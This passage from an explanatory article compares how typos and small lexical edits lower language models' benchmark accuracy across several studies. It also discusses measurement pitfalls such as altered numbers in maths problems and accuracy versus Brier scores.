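Their results again show that the choice of score affects a comparison. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, heavy typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score from 78.4% to 52.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 56.0% to 37.7%. ChatGPT, the more accurate model, was less robust by absolute drop, losing 25.5 points compared with Llama's 18.3, but the two were about equally robust by relative drop, since each lost about 33% of its original score.

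### Newer models

Some of the newest evidence comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They altered one character in a tenth of the words, either by replacing it with a neighbouring key or by swapping it with the next letter. The table averages accuracy over four benchmarks, covering yes-or-no questions, common sense and mathematics:

| | Unaltered | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
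|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Neighbouring-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Clean accuracy was almost the same in both modes, so it can't explain the difference. GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B also had similar clean accuracy, but swapped letters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 6 points and Qwen's by almost 17. Newer models haven't clearly become more robust, since neighbouring-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy slightly more than the much older GPT-4o's.

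The result for reasoning seems to contradict Brittlebench, where reasoning helped Claude slightly. But Zhu and colleagues tested the OpenAI models on only 100 items per benchmark, so the gap between GPT-5.4's two modes on altered questions is about 23 answers out of 400. If the two modes' errors were independent, that gap would be about two standard errors.

A larger problem is that the edits could change numbers. Replacing the 4 in "4 apples" with a character from a neighbouring key can turn it into a 5, which changes the correct answer. On GSM8K, swapped letters or digits turned 77% of the open models' correct answers into errors when the swap affected a number, and 33% when it didn't. A model could be marked wrong for reasoning carefully about the altered problem and right for remembering the original answer, which might partly explain why reasoning appeared to do harm. Romanou and colleagues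 avoided the problem by protecting equations and mathematical expressions from typos.

In Brittlebench, word-level edits to GSM8K problems lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 3.2 points. This small drop is hard to interpret because the model's starting score probably reflects the prompt or the grading more than its mathematical ability. The model scored 53.8% on the unaltered problems, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 95% on a sample of 100. Adding material such as a persona or an emotional phrase also raised the Brittlebench score by 12 points.

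Milder edits have much smaller effects. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and found average accuracy losses of 0.63 to 1.79 points at the highest intensity. Keyboard typos reduced accuracy the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. In both model families, the larger models lost less accuracy.

But the larger models' probabilities weren't always more robust. The French study also used the Brier score, which for a single answer can be calculated as the squared difference between the model's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. If a typo lowers a model's confidence in the correct answer from 95% to 55%, the model still gets the item right, so accuracy and output consistency stay the same, but the Brier score for that item rises from 0.0025 to 0.2025. Accuracy doesn't show this loss of robustness, which matters to anyone who uses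 a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check.
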